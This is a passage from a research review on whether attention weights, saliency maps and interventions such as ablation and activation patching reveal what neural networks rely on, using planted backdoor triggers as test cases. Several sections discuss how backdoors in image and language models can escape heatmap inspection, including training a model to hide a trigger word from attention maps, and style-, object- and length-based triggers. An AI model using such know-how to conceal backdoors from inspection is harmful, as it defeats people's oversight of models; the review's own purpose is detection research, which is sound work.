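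$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how far the two models' predictions differ, the second measures how far their weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The method worked on all four remaining datasets. On IMDb, one such model scored 0.906 with weights that differed on average by well over half the maximum possible amount. The alternative weights were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace, but trained models produced them.

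In the last test, a diagnostic, Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simpler model that processes each word separately, and gave it fixed weights from various sources. Its F1 scores measure how well each set of weights picks out useful words.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
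| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative recurrent model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights performed better than the alternative ones on every dataset except Anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that the positive anemia cases depend on a few indicative words, so the second model could not move its weights as far from the original ones.

On Diabetes, the alternative model that supplied those weights had an F1 score of 0.690, against 0.775 for the original, so its weights may be worse partly because the model is worse. IMDb gives a fairer comparison because the alternative model scored 0.905 there, about the same as the original. Its weights were still much less useful to the simple model.

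This is good evidence that ordinary training tends to put weight on informative words. It doesn't establish faithfulness, because the diagnostic measures how useful the weights are to a different model. The IMDb result also supports part of Jain and Wallace's case. Two models can be equally accurate even though only one has weights that pick out useful words, and someone who saw only one model's heatmap and accuracy couldn't tell which kind it was. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that this should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation".

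*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes a method by Pruthi and colleagues that trains a model to give little attention weight to chosen words while still relying on them. An attacker who controls a text classifier's training could probably use this method to keep a trigger word from standing out on an attention map.

### Removing the words with the most weight

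Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed chosen attention weights by setting them to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their models sorted online questions by topic and predicted review ratings. In models with attention over sentences, removing the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

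Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight until the model's predicted class changed. This usually took fewer removals than a random order, but often many more than an order based on the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight. In every model whose encoder gave each item context from the others, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. When the encoder added no such context, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

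One disadvantage of attention in this test is that its weights have no sign. A sentence with a large weight may count against the predicted class, in which case removing it makes the model more confident. The gradient distinguishes sentences that support the predicted class from those that count against it.

Bastings and Filippova argue that a developer who wants to know which words mattered for a prediction should use a saliency method rather than attention weights. Most saliency methods follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, while attention weights describe one point in the middle. Gradients also take little compute. They concede that saliency methods have failures too, and the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers some of the methods they list. They show that saliency methods address the developer's question, but not that the methods answer it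 correctly.

They also warn against generalising from text classification. A translation model gets much worse when its attention weights are made equal, while many classifiers hardly change, so the debate may have centred on the models in which attention matters least.

### Attention in language models

Two studies from 2026 tested the link between attention and behaviour in transformer language models. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured whether increasing attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which some researchers think help a model carry context forward, made models better at using earlier text. They added a constant to these tokens' attention scores in every layer and head.

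With the largest constant, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and a LLaMA model with about one billion parameters did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B improved slightly over short distances and got slightly worse over long ones, so its net change was near zero. A larger LLaMA model got worse, but Dangal and Shakya ran it with only two random seeds.

This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the attention directly. But they confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90 positions. The increase was also modest, so a larger one might still have an effect. All the models had fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

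Dangal and Shakya also argue that the rate at which attention fades with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their figures support this less than the paper suggests. At a distance of 80 tokens, average attention had fallen by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in the smaller LLaMA model and 82% in OPT-1.3B. These models picked out the right name in 10%, 58.5% and 84% of trials respectively, so models whose attention fell less retrieved the name more often. But three models that differ in many ways are too few to show whether the fading rate predicts retrieval.

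*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, January 2026) studied why a language model sometimes uses a word it has been told not to use. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts such as "The capital of France is", with an instruction not to use the natural answer. One hypothesis was that the model fails when it pays too much attention to the forbidden word in the instruction. Among prompts where the forbidden word was the most likely answer, average attention to it was slightly lower in failures (0.011) than in successes (0.012).

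Rana also looked for a pattern in which the forbidden word gets more attention than the words "Do not". This occurred in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. The first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells* sorted the failures into types without comparing them with successes. Rana added that comparison in a corrected version, which concludes that the attention pattern can't be what causes failure.

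The outputs of the attention layers differed more than the weights did. For the same group of prompts, the last attention layer lowered the forbidden word's score by 1.2 in successes but only 0.8 in failures. The last feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, raised it by 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures. A heatmap of attention weights would show neither difference. Averaging over heads could also hide the effect of a single important head.

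To test what caused the output, Rana replaced the model's internal state at the answer position with its state from a run without the instruction. When the model had successfully avoided the forbidden word, doing this after the last layer raised that word's probability by 0.38. This figure is just the difference between the two runs, because the state after the last layer fully determines the next word. The results from earlier layers are more informative. Replacing the state one layer earlier raised the probability by 0.24, and replacing it in the first 18 layers had no effect. Replacing the output of any single attention layer changed the probability by at most 0.10. The instruction therefore affects the answer position only in later layers, and no single attention layer carries most of that effect.

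### Attention sinks

In many language models, the first token of a text gets a huge share of the attention, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks appear even when the text consists of random tokens. In Llama-2-7B, the weight on the first token is low in the earliest layers and jumps around the second layer, just as the token's internal vector becomes extremely long.

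The usual explanation for attention sinks is that softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to pass on must still put its weight somewhere. The weight does the least harm on a token whose value is close to zero. This makes the sink the brightest spot in a heatmap, even though it contributes almost nothing to the head's output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that if a head puts all its weight on one token and passes on nothing, that token's value must be exactly zero. The separator tokens in BERT seem to play a similar role.

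*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which a model must act only when a particular token appears. It proves that in at least one layer, at some position without that token, nearly all the attention must go to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. Computing the weights in other ways, such as with a ReLU instead of softmax, removes the sinks. A backdoor also acts only when its trigger appears, so if a head carried one, its attention map on clean text might show only a sink, as the maps of many harmless heads do.

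A model may still need the sink even if the sink contributes very little. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.95 on a first token with a value of zero, and 0.05 on a word with a value of size 4. Its output has size 0.2. Deleting the first token raises the word's weight to 1 and the size of the output to 4, twenty times as much. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the first token can badly damage models trained with it, even though many of the heads that use it as a sink seem to be of limited use. Removing a token and rescaling the weights, as Serrano and Smith did, can therefore measure the effect of amplifying the other tokens as well as that of losing the removed one.

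*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) lists several designs that reduce attention sinks, including gates that limit what a head passes on. A head with such a gate can stay inactive without a sink, but anyone reading its attention weights also has to account for the gate.

### Bright spots in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. Many have a summary token that collects information about the whole picture. Attention maps for these models usually plot the weights from the summary token to each patch in the last layer, averaged over heads. In several large models, these maps have isolated bright spots over plain background areas of the picture.

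*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) proposed that vision transformers reuse uninformative patches, such as a piece of sky, to store information about the whole picture. Its remedy was to train the models with a few extra blank tokens, called registers, to store this information instead. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments. The bright patches in the largest version of the DINOv2 model had unusually long internal vectors, and the researchers tested what these vectors contained.

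| Simple classifier trained on one patch's vector | Ordinary patch | Patch with a very long vector |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the patch's position (%) | 45.48 | 7.60 |
| Identifies what the picture shows (%) | 50.04 | 68.33 |

The bright patches had lost most of the information about their own location and contained more about the whole picture. The map therefore accurately shows where the summary token draws its information from, but a bright patch of sky doesn't mean that the sky mattered. Someone checking for a backdoor could easily mistake such a patch for a trigger.

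Adding registers removed the bright spots from the attention maps, and the largest model's ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, from 86.90% to 87.29%. The cleaner maps are more plausible but not necessarily more faithful, because a heatmap drawn only over the patches leaves out any attention weight on the registers, which may now hold the information that the bright patches used to hold.

The explanation doesn't fit every model. Baxevanakis and colleagues found a bright spot in a smaller DINOv2 model whose patch did not have an especially long vector. In PVTv2, a model that processes pictures at several resolutions, long patch vectors were perfect for identifying the patch's position but worse than ordinary ones for identifying the picture. So patches with long vectors can have different roles in different architectures.

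### When attention patterns help

Attention weights record exactly how a head mixed its inputs. Together with the value vectors, they can show that a word contributed little to a head's output. If a word has a weight of 0.001 and a value vector of magnitude 5, it adds at most 0.005 to that head's output at that position. The word could still affect the answer through other heads, or through other positions that already contain information from it.

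The weights are a better guide to which input words matter when the encoder mixes little information between words, as in the simple models of Jain and Wallace, and when a few words determine the answer. Retraining the model with equal weights is a useful first check, because if performance doesn't fall, there is little point in interpreting the learned weights.

Attention patterns are also a good source of hypotheses about what a head does. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* describes a head that spreads its attention in varied ways on computer code but puts nearly all of it on the first token in Wikipedia text. This suggests that the head does something useful on code and little on Wikipedia text. Disabling it on both kinds of text would test this, since predictions should get worse only on code if the hypothesis is right.

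*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) used this kind of intervention to study the bright spots in vision transformers. It traced the long vectors to particular neurons and, without retraining the model, moved those neurons' activity to an extra blank token as the model ran. Changing the suspected neurons gives much stronger evidence about where the spots come from than looking at more maps.

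The same approach could work for a poisoned language model. A researcher who knows the trigger could look for heads that put their weight on the first token in clean text but on the trigger when it is present. Those heads might carry the backdoor. To test this, the researcher could disable them and see whether this lowers the attack success rate more than disabling the same number of other heads does.

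## Do maps find the cause when researchers planted it?

For most photographs, nobody knows which pixels a network relied on, so nobody can tell whether its saliency map is right. Researchers can instead plant a cause themselves by adding a feature, such as a white square, to some of the training images so that the network learns to depend on it. They confirm that it does by running the network on images with and without the feature, then check whether the map highlights the feature.

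With the behavioural check, researchers don't have to rely on opinions about what the network should be using. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that, because of confirmation bias, people tend to trust a map that highlights the main object even if the network was using something else. For text, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that planting a shortcut lets researchers know what the model relies on, which they can't learn from human annotations of the important words.

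A backdoor can pass this check almost perfectly. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) poisoned a classifier for the small CIFAR-10 images. The poisoned classifier assigned every triggered test image to the attacker's class, while a clean network did so for 0.8% of them.

Networks are less certain to use other planted features. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) examines an earlier benchmark in which the background of each photograph always matched the label, "dog" or "bird". The network could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, though the benchmark's designers assumed that it must be using the background. Zhou and colleagues object similarly to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019),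 because a model that classifies backgrounds may ignore a foreground object, even one that goes with the label.

To solve this, they take photographs of two bird species and keep or flip each label at random, so that the bird no longer predicts the label. They then add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive. A network that uses only the bird will be right about half the time, so one that gets over 95% of new images right must be using the watermark or its absence.

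### Scoring a map

A common score is intersection over union. Researchers draw a box $B'$ around the brightest part of the map and compare it with the box $B$ around the planted feature:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of } B \cap B'}{\text{area of } B \cup B'}$$

Suppose the trigger is a square of 20 by 20 pixels, with an area of 400 pixels. If the map's box covers only the left half of the trigger, the overlap is 200 and the union is 400, so the score is 0.5. If the map's box is 40 by 20 and contains the whole trigger, the overlap is 400 and the union is 800, so the score is again 0.5. Painting over the first box would leave half of the trigger in place, while painting over the second would remove the whole trigger.

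Zhou and colleagues instead add up the absolute scores $s_i$ inside the planted region $F$ and divide by the total for the image:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

This figure has to be compared with the size of the region. If the region covers 40% of the image, a map of random scores will have about 40% of its total there.

### Backdoor triggers as the known answer

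Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested seven methods on 36 poisoned versions of VGG16, ResNet50 and AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs. Half had one trigger, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The others had eight target classes, with triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape. The triggers were either in the bottom right corner or at random positions.

Besides the overlap, Lin and colleagues measured a recovery rate. They replaced everything inside the map's box with pixels from the original photograph and counted how often the network returned to the correct class. The table gives both scores for the smallest square in the corner. LIME, the last method, repeatedly hides parts of an image and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs.

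| Method | VGG16: overlap | VGG16: recovery (%) | ResNet50: overlap | ResNet50: recovery (%) | AlexNet: overlap | AlexNet: recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.54 | 73 | 0.26 | 56 | 0.60 | 98 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.26 | 63 | 0.16 | 100 | 0.35 | 49 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.63 | 88 | 0.62 | 82 | 0.53 | 82 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 98 | 0.57 | 97 | 0.43 | 86 |

No method was best on every network. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM had the lowest overlap but a perfect recovery rate, because its box covered the whole trigger and a large area around it. A box that is too big can therefore score well on recovery.

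Lin and colleagues concluded that only LIME can reveal an entire trigger, but in their results LIME's average overlap with the trigger did not exceed 0.70 on any of the 36 networks. For corner triggers that differed in shape, the overlap was only 0.17 or 0.18, although the recovery rate was 100%.

A faithful map can have a low overlap with the planted region, because the network may need only some of the pixels the researchers changed. On VGG16, the gradient maps of large squares marked only the area around the edges. The network may have learned to detect the edges, in which case a faithful map should leave the middle dark. Lin and colleagues also found that a backdoor could keep working after they had restored most of the trigger's pixels to their original values.

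Yang and colleagues designed their benchmark, BackX, to avoid drawing boxes. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels of a triggered image with the same pixels from the clean original, and recorded how the attack success rate fell as they replaced more. They also measured trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that are among the highest-scoring. They tested nine methods on ResNet-family networks with two kinds of trigger: a visible watermark and an invisible pattern computed separately for each image.

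Gradient methods and relatives of Integrated Gradients generally did better than Grad-CAM on the watermark. Guided Grad-CAM was much better than plain Grad-CAM, as Lin and colleagues had also found. But the results depended on settings that papers often don't report, such as whether to take absolute values and whether to explain the raw class score or the probability. More visible triggers were not easier to locate.

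Yang and colleagues left ImageNet out of their invisible-trigger test because replacing random pixels easily disabled the backdoor on that dataset, so even a useless map would have scored well. Any recovery score needs to be compared with the score for random pixels before it counts as evidence for a map.

An edge detector is an even harder baseline to beat. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 attribution methods on images containing a patch trigger and measured how well each map correlated with the patch's position. Most of the methods struggled to beat the edge detector, even though the researchers had blurred the patches' edges. Guided Grad-CAM builds on Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely change when the network's weights are randomised, so some of its success in the other two studies may come from outlines.

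### Artefacts in bird photographs and beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on their relabelled bird photographs. The artefact was a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue, confined to part of the image. In the 70% of networks that reached over 95% accuracy, nearly all of the attribution should have been inside the altered region. When that region covered 40% of the image, SHAP, the best of the five methods, put an average of 69% of its attribution there.

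As a network became more accurate during training, it had to be relying more on the artefact. Only the SHAP maps for watermarks consistently showed this increase. The maps were also better at marking a watermark than at marking where one was missing, even though a missing watermark is a valid reason to predict the negative class.

They ran a similar test on attention weights. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Recurrent networks with an attention layer learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy. Across 11 training runs, the articles received 10.3% of the attention on average and made up 7.9% of the words.

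In another version, only the articles in the second half of each review carried information. Those in the first half were all the same word, chosen at random. The networks put about as much attention on the useless articles as on the useful ones. This is likely because recurrent networks mix information between words, but a person looking at the heatmap would still not have found the cause.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a flaw

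In all of these tests, the researchers knew what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether maps also help someone who doesn't. It used three spurious signals, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to the task. One was a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of the youngest children, in a task of estimating bone age. The others were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

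The researchers measured how much a network relied on a signal by adding it to images the network had put in other classes and counting how many switched to the signal's class. They called a network flawed if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal.

The table compares maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The score is SSIM, the measure of visual similarity used in the randomisation tests, where values above about 0.75 count as high. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image.

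| Method | Bone age, flawed network | Bone age, normal network | Dog breeds, flawed network | Dog breeds, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Maps of both the flawed and the normal networks marked the tag, so the results in the first and third columns are less encouraging than they look. For dog breeds, the gradient maps of the network that ignored the tag were closer to the ideal than those of the network that relied on it. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence of reliance unless the tag is dark in a normal network's map of the same image. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

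Adebayo and colleagues imitated someone who doesn't know the signal by comparing maps of flawed and normal networks on images without it. The similarity for bone age and the tag was 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation, so its maps would hardly help anyone notice the flaw. With the other three methods it was between 0.35 and 0.39, low enough to suggest a visible difference, but different random seeds can cause one too. Someone inspecting a single suspect network would also have no normal one to compare it with.

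*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown signals and proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation in that setting.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people who had not been warned about spurious signals, the median rating for the flawed model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps seem to have lowered people's confidence, but not enough for them to reject the model. With a warning, the median for SmoothGrad was still 3. Only people who used TCAV, a method that tests how much a network depends on a concept the user names, rejected the flawed model, with a median of 2.

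The difference between known and unknown causes is even larger for backdoors, because a defender may have only clean images, whose maps need not show the trigger. For this reason, Casper and colleagues also tested tools that build new images to provoke a chosen output. These tools did better than the attribution methods despite having less information, but still left much room for improvement. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) turned the search for triggers into a contest, in which one challenge was to find four secret triggers by any means.

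### Triggers without a location

Scores based on location assume that the trigger is in one part of the image. If the trigger covers the whole image, every map has an Attr% of 100, even a map of random noise. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests its detector on seven standard attacks, most of which alter the whole image, for example with a wave pattern or a slight warp.

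A style can also be a trigger. In one backdoor that Casper and colleagues planted, redrawing any photograph with the texture of a jaguar's coat made the network classify it as a vizsla, a breed of dog, 98.1% of the time. The style consists of relations between pixels all over the picture, so there is no correct place for a heatmap to mark. Casper and colleagues ran their location test only on patches.

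They also used ordinary objects as triggers, so that the network classified photographs containing a fork as "cicada". A map could highlight the fork, but that wouldn't show whether the network was relying on the backdoor or on the usual link between forks and food. These triggers worked on only 31% to 43% of images, so a researcher would first have to select the images in which the fork changed the classification.

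For text, *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. When the trigger was instead an odd word at the start, Integrated Gradients put most of the score on that word. When the trigger was length, the score spread over the words around and after the threshold. Any other words in those positions would have had the same effect, but a reader of the map might conclude that these particular words mattered. The researchers treated the map only as a reason to run controlled interventions to identify the signal that activates the backdoor.

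### What can go wrong with deletion tests

Deletion tests don't require a planted region. They remove the parts of an input that a map scores highest and measure how far the class score falls. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026), a study of vision transformers, sets an image's 196 patches to zero one at a time, once from the highest map score to the lowest and once in the reverse order.

The damaged images are unlike real ones, so the class score may fall even if the network has lost no important evidence. If a poisoned network's trigger were a black square, blanking out patches in black might even activate the backdoor that the researcher was trying to remove.

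*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) shows a related problem with maps optimised to score well. Without extra constraints, these maps made ResNet50 predict the target class from an all-black input 97.1% of the time, and a vision transformer 99.5% of the time. The map itself supplied the evidence for the class, so a good score did not mean that it had found the evidence in the photograph. Constraining the optimisation reduced both figures to 0.1%.

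Zhou and colleagues describe a failure that occurs even when the altered inputs are normal. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two patches is present, and both are. Removing the first patch changes nothing, and removing the second drops the output to 0, so all the credit goes to whichever patch is removed last. Retraining the network on the altered images means they are no longer unfamiliar to it, but the retrained network may learn to use something else. If it does equally well without a feature that the original network relied on, the test result will wrongly suggest that the feature didn't matter.

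Lin and colleagues and Yang and colleagues replaced triggers with the original pixels. This avoids blank patches but requires the clean image, which a defender usually lacks. Yang and colleagues also concede that a partly restored image may still differ slightly from the training data.

Language models have the same problem with missing words. Some researchers therefore use a softer test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) point out that a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more words in this test, which can raise its result without making it more faithful.

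They correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method has the same average score. If one method scores two words 0.64 and 0.36 and another scores them 0.8 and 0.6, the averages are 0.5 and 0.7. Squaring the second pair gives the first, so the original difference in test results would not have come from any disagreement about which word mattered more. With this correction, no method was consistently best on Llama and Mistral models at picking out words that are sufficient for the output.

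### Vision transformers and language models

Lin and colleagues and Yang and colleagues ranked their methods on convolutional networks, and those rankings may not hold for newer designs. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight networks, seven of them vision transformers or hybrids. They ranked the methods by how often a map's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object. The average rank correlation between pairs of networks was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings. Between ResNet-50 and one of the newest transformers, it was 0.17.

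The object usually fills so much of the photograph that a random pixel lands in its box about 60% of the time. Grad-CAM scored 100% on a transformer called Swin-B, but only 51% of its map's brightness was on the object, compared with 18% for a random map. Nishankar and colleagues used ordinary photographs without a planted cause, so the background might also have been useful to a network. Their scores measure how well a map matches the object's outline, so they can't establish which method is most faithful.

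Planted words provide a better test for language models. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted simple word shortcuts in the training data of text classifiers, including BERT, and checked whether attribution methods ranked those words near the top. Some of the most popular configurations of these methods did poorly, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked very well on BERT. A developer can repeat this check on their own type of model before trusting a method, and Zhou and colleagues recommend such a trial run.

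A method that finds planted causes may still fail on real data. Chaszczewicz cautions that results from datasets with known answers don't necessarily generalise. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn backdoors as particularly strong associations, so a natural shortcut may be harder to find than a planted one.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares poisoned language models with clean ones on text that contains the trigger. In certain attention heads, the trigger words received much more attention in the poisoned models, and higher attribution scores too. The clean models are the right control because an odd word might attract attention in any model. But the researchers chose those heads because their attention shifts to the trigger, and only someone who already knows the trigger can choose heads that way.

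## What evidence would show how a network or a defence works?

A map can correctly mark a planted trigger without showing what the network does with it. Hu and colleagues set out six questions to answer in going from an observation to a mechanism. The table applies them to the road-sign network that classifies any image with a white square as "speed limit".

| Step | Question about the poisoned network |
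|---|---|
| Measurement | Would another way of measuring give the same result? |
| Object of study | Is the backdoor in single units, in a group of units or spread across a layer? |
| Use of information | Do later layers use the signal that a square is present? |
| Causal role | Does a given part detect the square, pass the signal on or raise the "speed limit" score? |
| Organisation | How do these parts depend on one another? |
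| Invariance | Which of these answers hold for a network trained from another random seed? |

Researchers can miss a mechanism if they study the wrong thing, such as single neurons instead of a population. Hu and colleagues cite work on the brain's prefrontal cortex in which researchers excluded the neurons that respond selectively to details of a task, and the activity of the remaining neurons together still revealed those details. Researchers also often look for information in a network with a probe, a small classifier trained to read it from the network's activations. A successful probe doesn't show that later layers use that information, because networks can encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require.

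To illustrate how a network's organisation can be studied, Hu and colleagues describe experiments on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced a planning area in one half of the brain, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced the area in both halves, activity did not recover in time. Only the two results together show that either half could evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

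A heatmap provides only a measurement. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, likewise conclude that neither saliency maps nor attention weights explain a mechanism by themselves.

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers answer the questions about use and causal role mainly with two interventions. Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another:

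1. Run the network on a stamped photograph and save its activations.
2. Run it on the same photograph without the stamp.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one component's activation with the saved one, and measure how far the output moves towards the attacker's class.

*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the same procedure with text. If an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes a model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", that activation is enough to change the answer in this context. The method also works on image networks, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* applies it to each feed-forward module of a vision transformer that classifies pictures of sounds.

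Suppose the road-sign network computes the margin $M = 6A - 2C$ and outputs "speed limit" when the margin is positive and "stop" otherwise. Unit $A$ is 1 if there is a white square and 0 otherwise. Unit $C$ responds to an octagonal outline and is 2 for every stop sign.

| Run on a stop sign | A | C | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped | 1 | 2 | 2 | Speed limit |
| Unstamped | 0 | 2 | −4 | Stop |
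| Stamped, A ablated | 0 | 2 | −4 | Stop |
| Stamped, C ablated | 1 | 0 | 6 | Speed limit |
| Unstamped, A patched from the stamped run | 1 | 2 | 2 | Speed limit |
| Unstamped, C patched from the stamped run | 0 | 2 | −4 | Stop |

Researchers often report patching results as a recovery percentage:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{unstamped}}}{M_{\text{stamped}} - M_{\text{unstamped}}} \times 100$$

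Patching gives 100% for $A$ and 0% for $C$. Ablating $C$ changes the margin by 4, so $C$ affects the output, but patching shows that it carries no information about the trigger. Someone who ran only the ablation could mistake $C$ for part of the backdoor.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several results. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to held-out examples.

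### Why interventions can mislead

The network could also have a second detector, $B$, that responds to the white square, with the margin now $6\max(A,B) - 2C$. Ablating either detector alone would leave the stamped sign's margin at 2, and only ablating both would stop the attack. A researcher who tested one unit at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although patching either one into the unstamped run would restore the full effect.

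Redundancy of this kind is common in transformers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment that removed a translation model's 48 attention heads one at a time. Only 17 of the removals did substantial damage. Some heads with clear attention patterns were dispensable, and some with patterns that were hard to read were critical.

Another complication is self-repair, in which other components seem to compensate for an ablated one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this is not a reaction to the ablation. Suppose one component adds 6 to a score and a second always subtracts a third of what the first adds, so the score is 4. Deleting the first component lowers the score by 4 rather than 6, because the second component's contribution rises from −2 to 0. That rise looks like a repair, but the second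 component is following the same rule as before.

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether other components switch on to compensate when a model's main neurons are suppressed. They used four language models that judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers turned these neurons' signal down in steps until it was reversed, rather than deleting it. The other components' contributions changed roughly in a straight line, whereas they should have stayed flat and then jumped if the components had switched on. Of the 81 downstream components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. The researchers had chosen components linked to words for truth and falsity, so other tasks may involve other kinds of self-repair.

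These results also show why ablations are hard to compare. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average removes different amounts of signal on different prompts. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists other choices that affect the result, including whether researchers measure probabilities or accuracy. It also cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that patching can change behaviour by activating a pathway that is inactive in normal use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that other researchers dispute how common this is. When it does happen, the intervention shows something the network could do but doesn't do on real inputs.

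### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a BERT network given random weights. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averages the activations for each sentence. Several patterns of activity correlate with whether the review was positive, at the usual threshold of statistical significance, and a probe predicts the sentiment better than chance. The correlations would no longer be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

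A second experiment is more worrying because the effects are large. The researchers used 1,000 sentences to train probes on each layer of the real BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. On one task, every layer of the real network did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. On a grammatical task, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Much of the grammatical information is already in the numbers that represent each word, and it survives a pass through random layers. Comparing a probe with guessing therefore credits the trained layers with information that was already in the input.

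The paper turns this comparison into a formal test. If $T$ is the result for the real network and $T_b$ is the result for random network $b$ out of $B$, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

If 4 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is 5/101, or just under 0.05. Researchers can create a null model by randomising the whole network, randomising a single block, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained network, and each choice tests a different claim.

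*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error.** The result changes with the random seed or the data, or it is a chance finding.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly, as when someone tries to find a single unit behind a backdoor that is spread over hundreds.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.
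- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** The researchers measured something other than what they claim. A dark corner in a heatmap, offered as proof that a trigger detector is gone, is an example.

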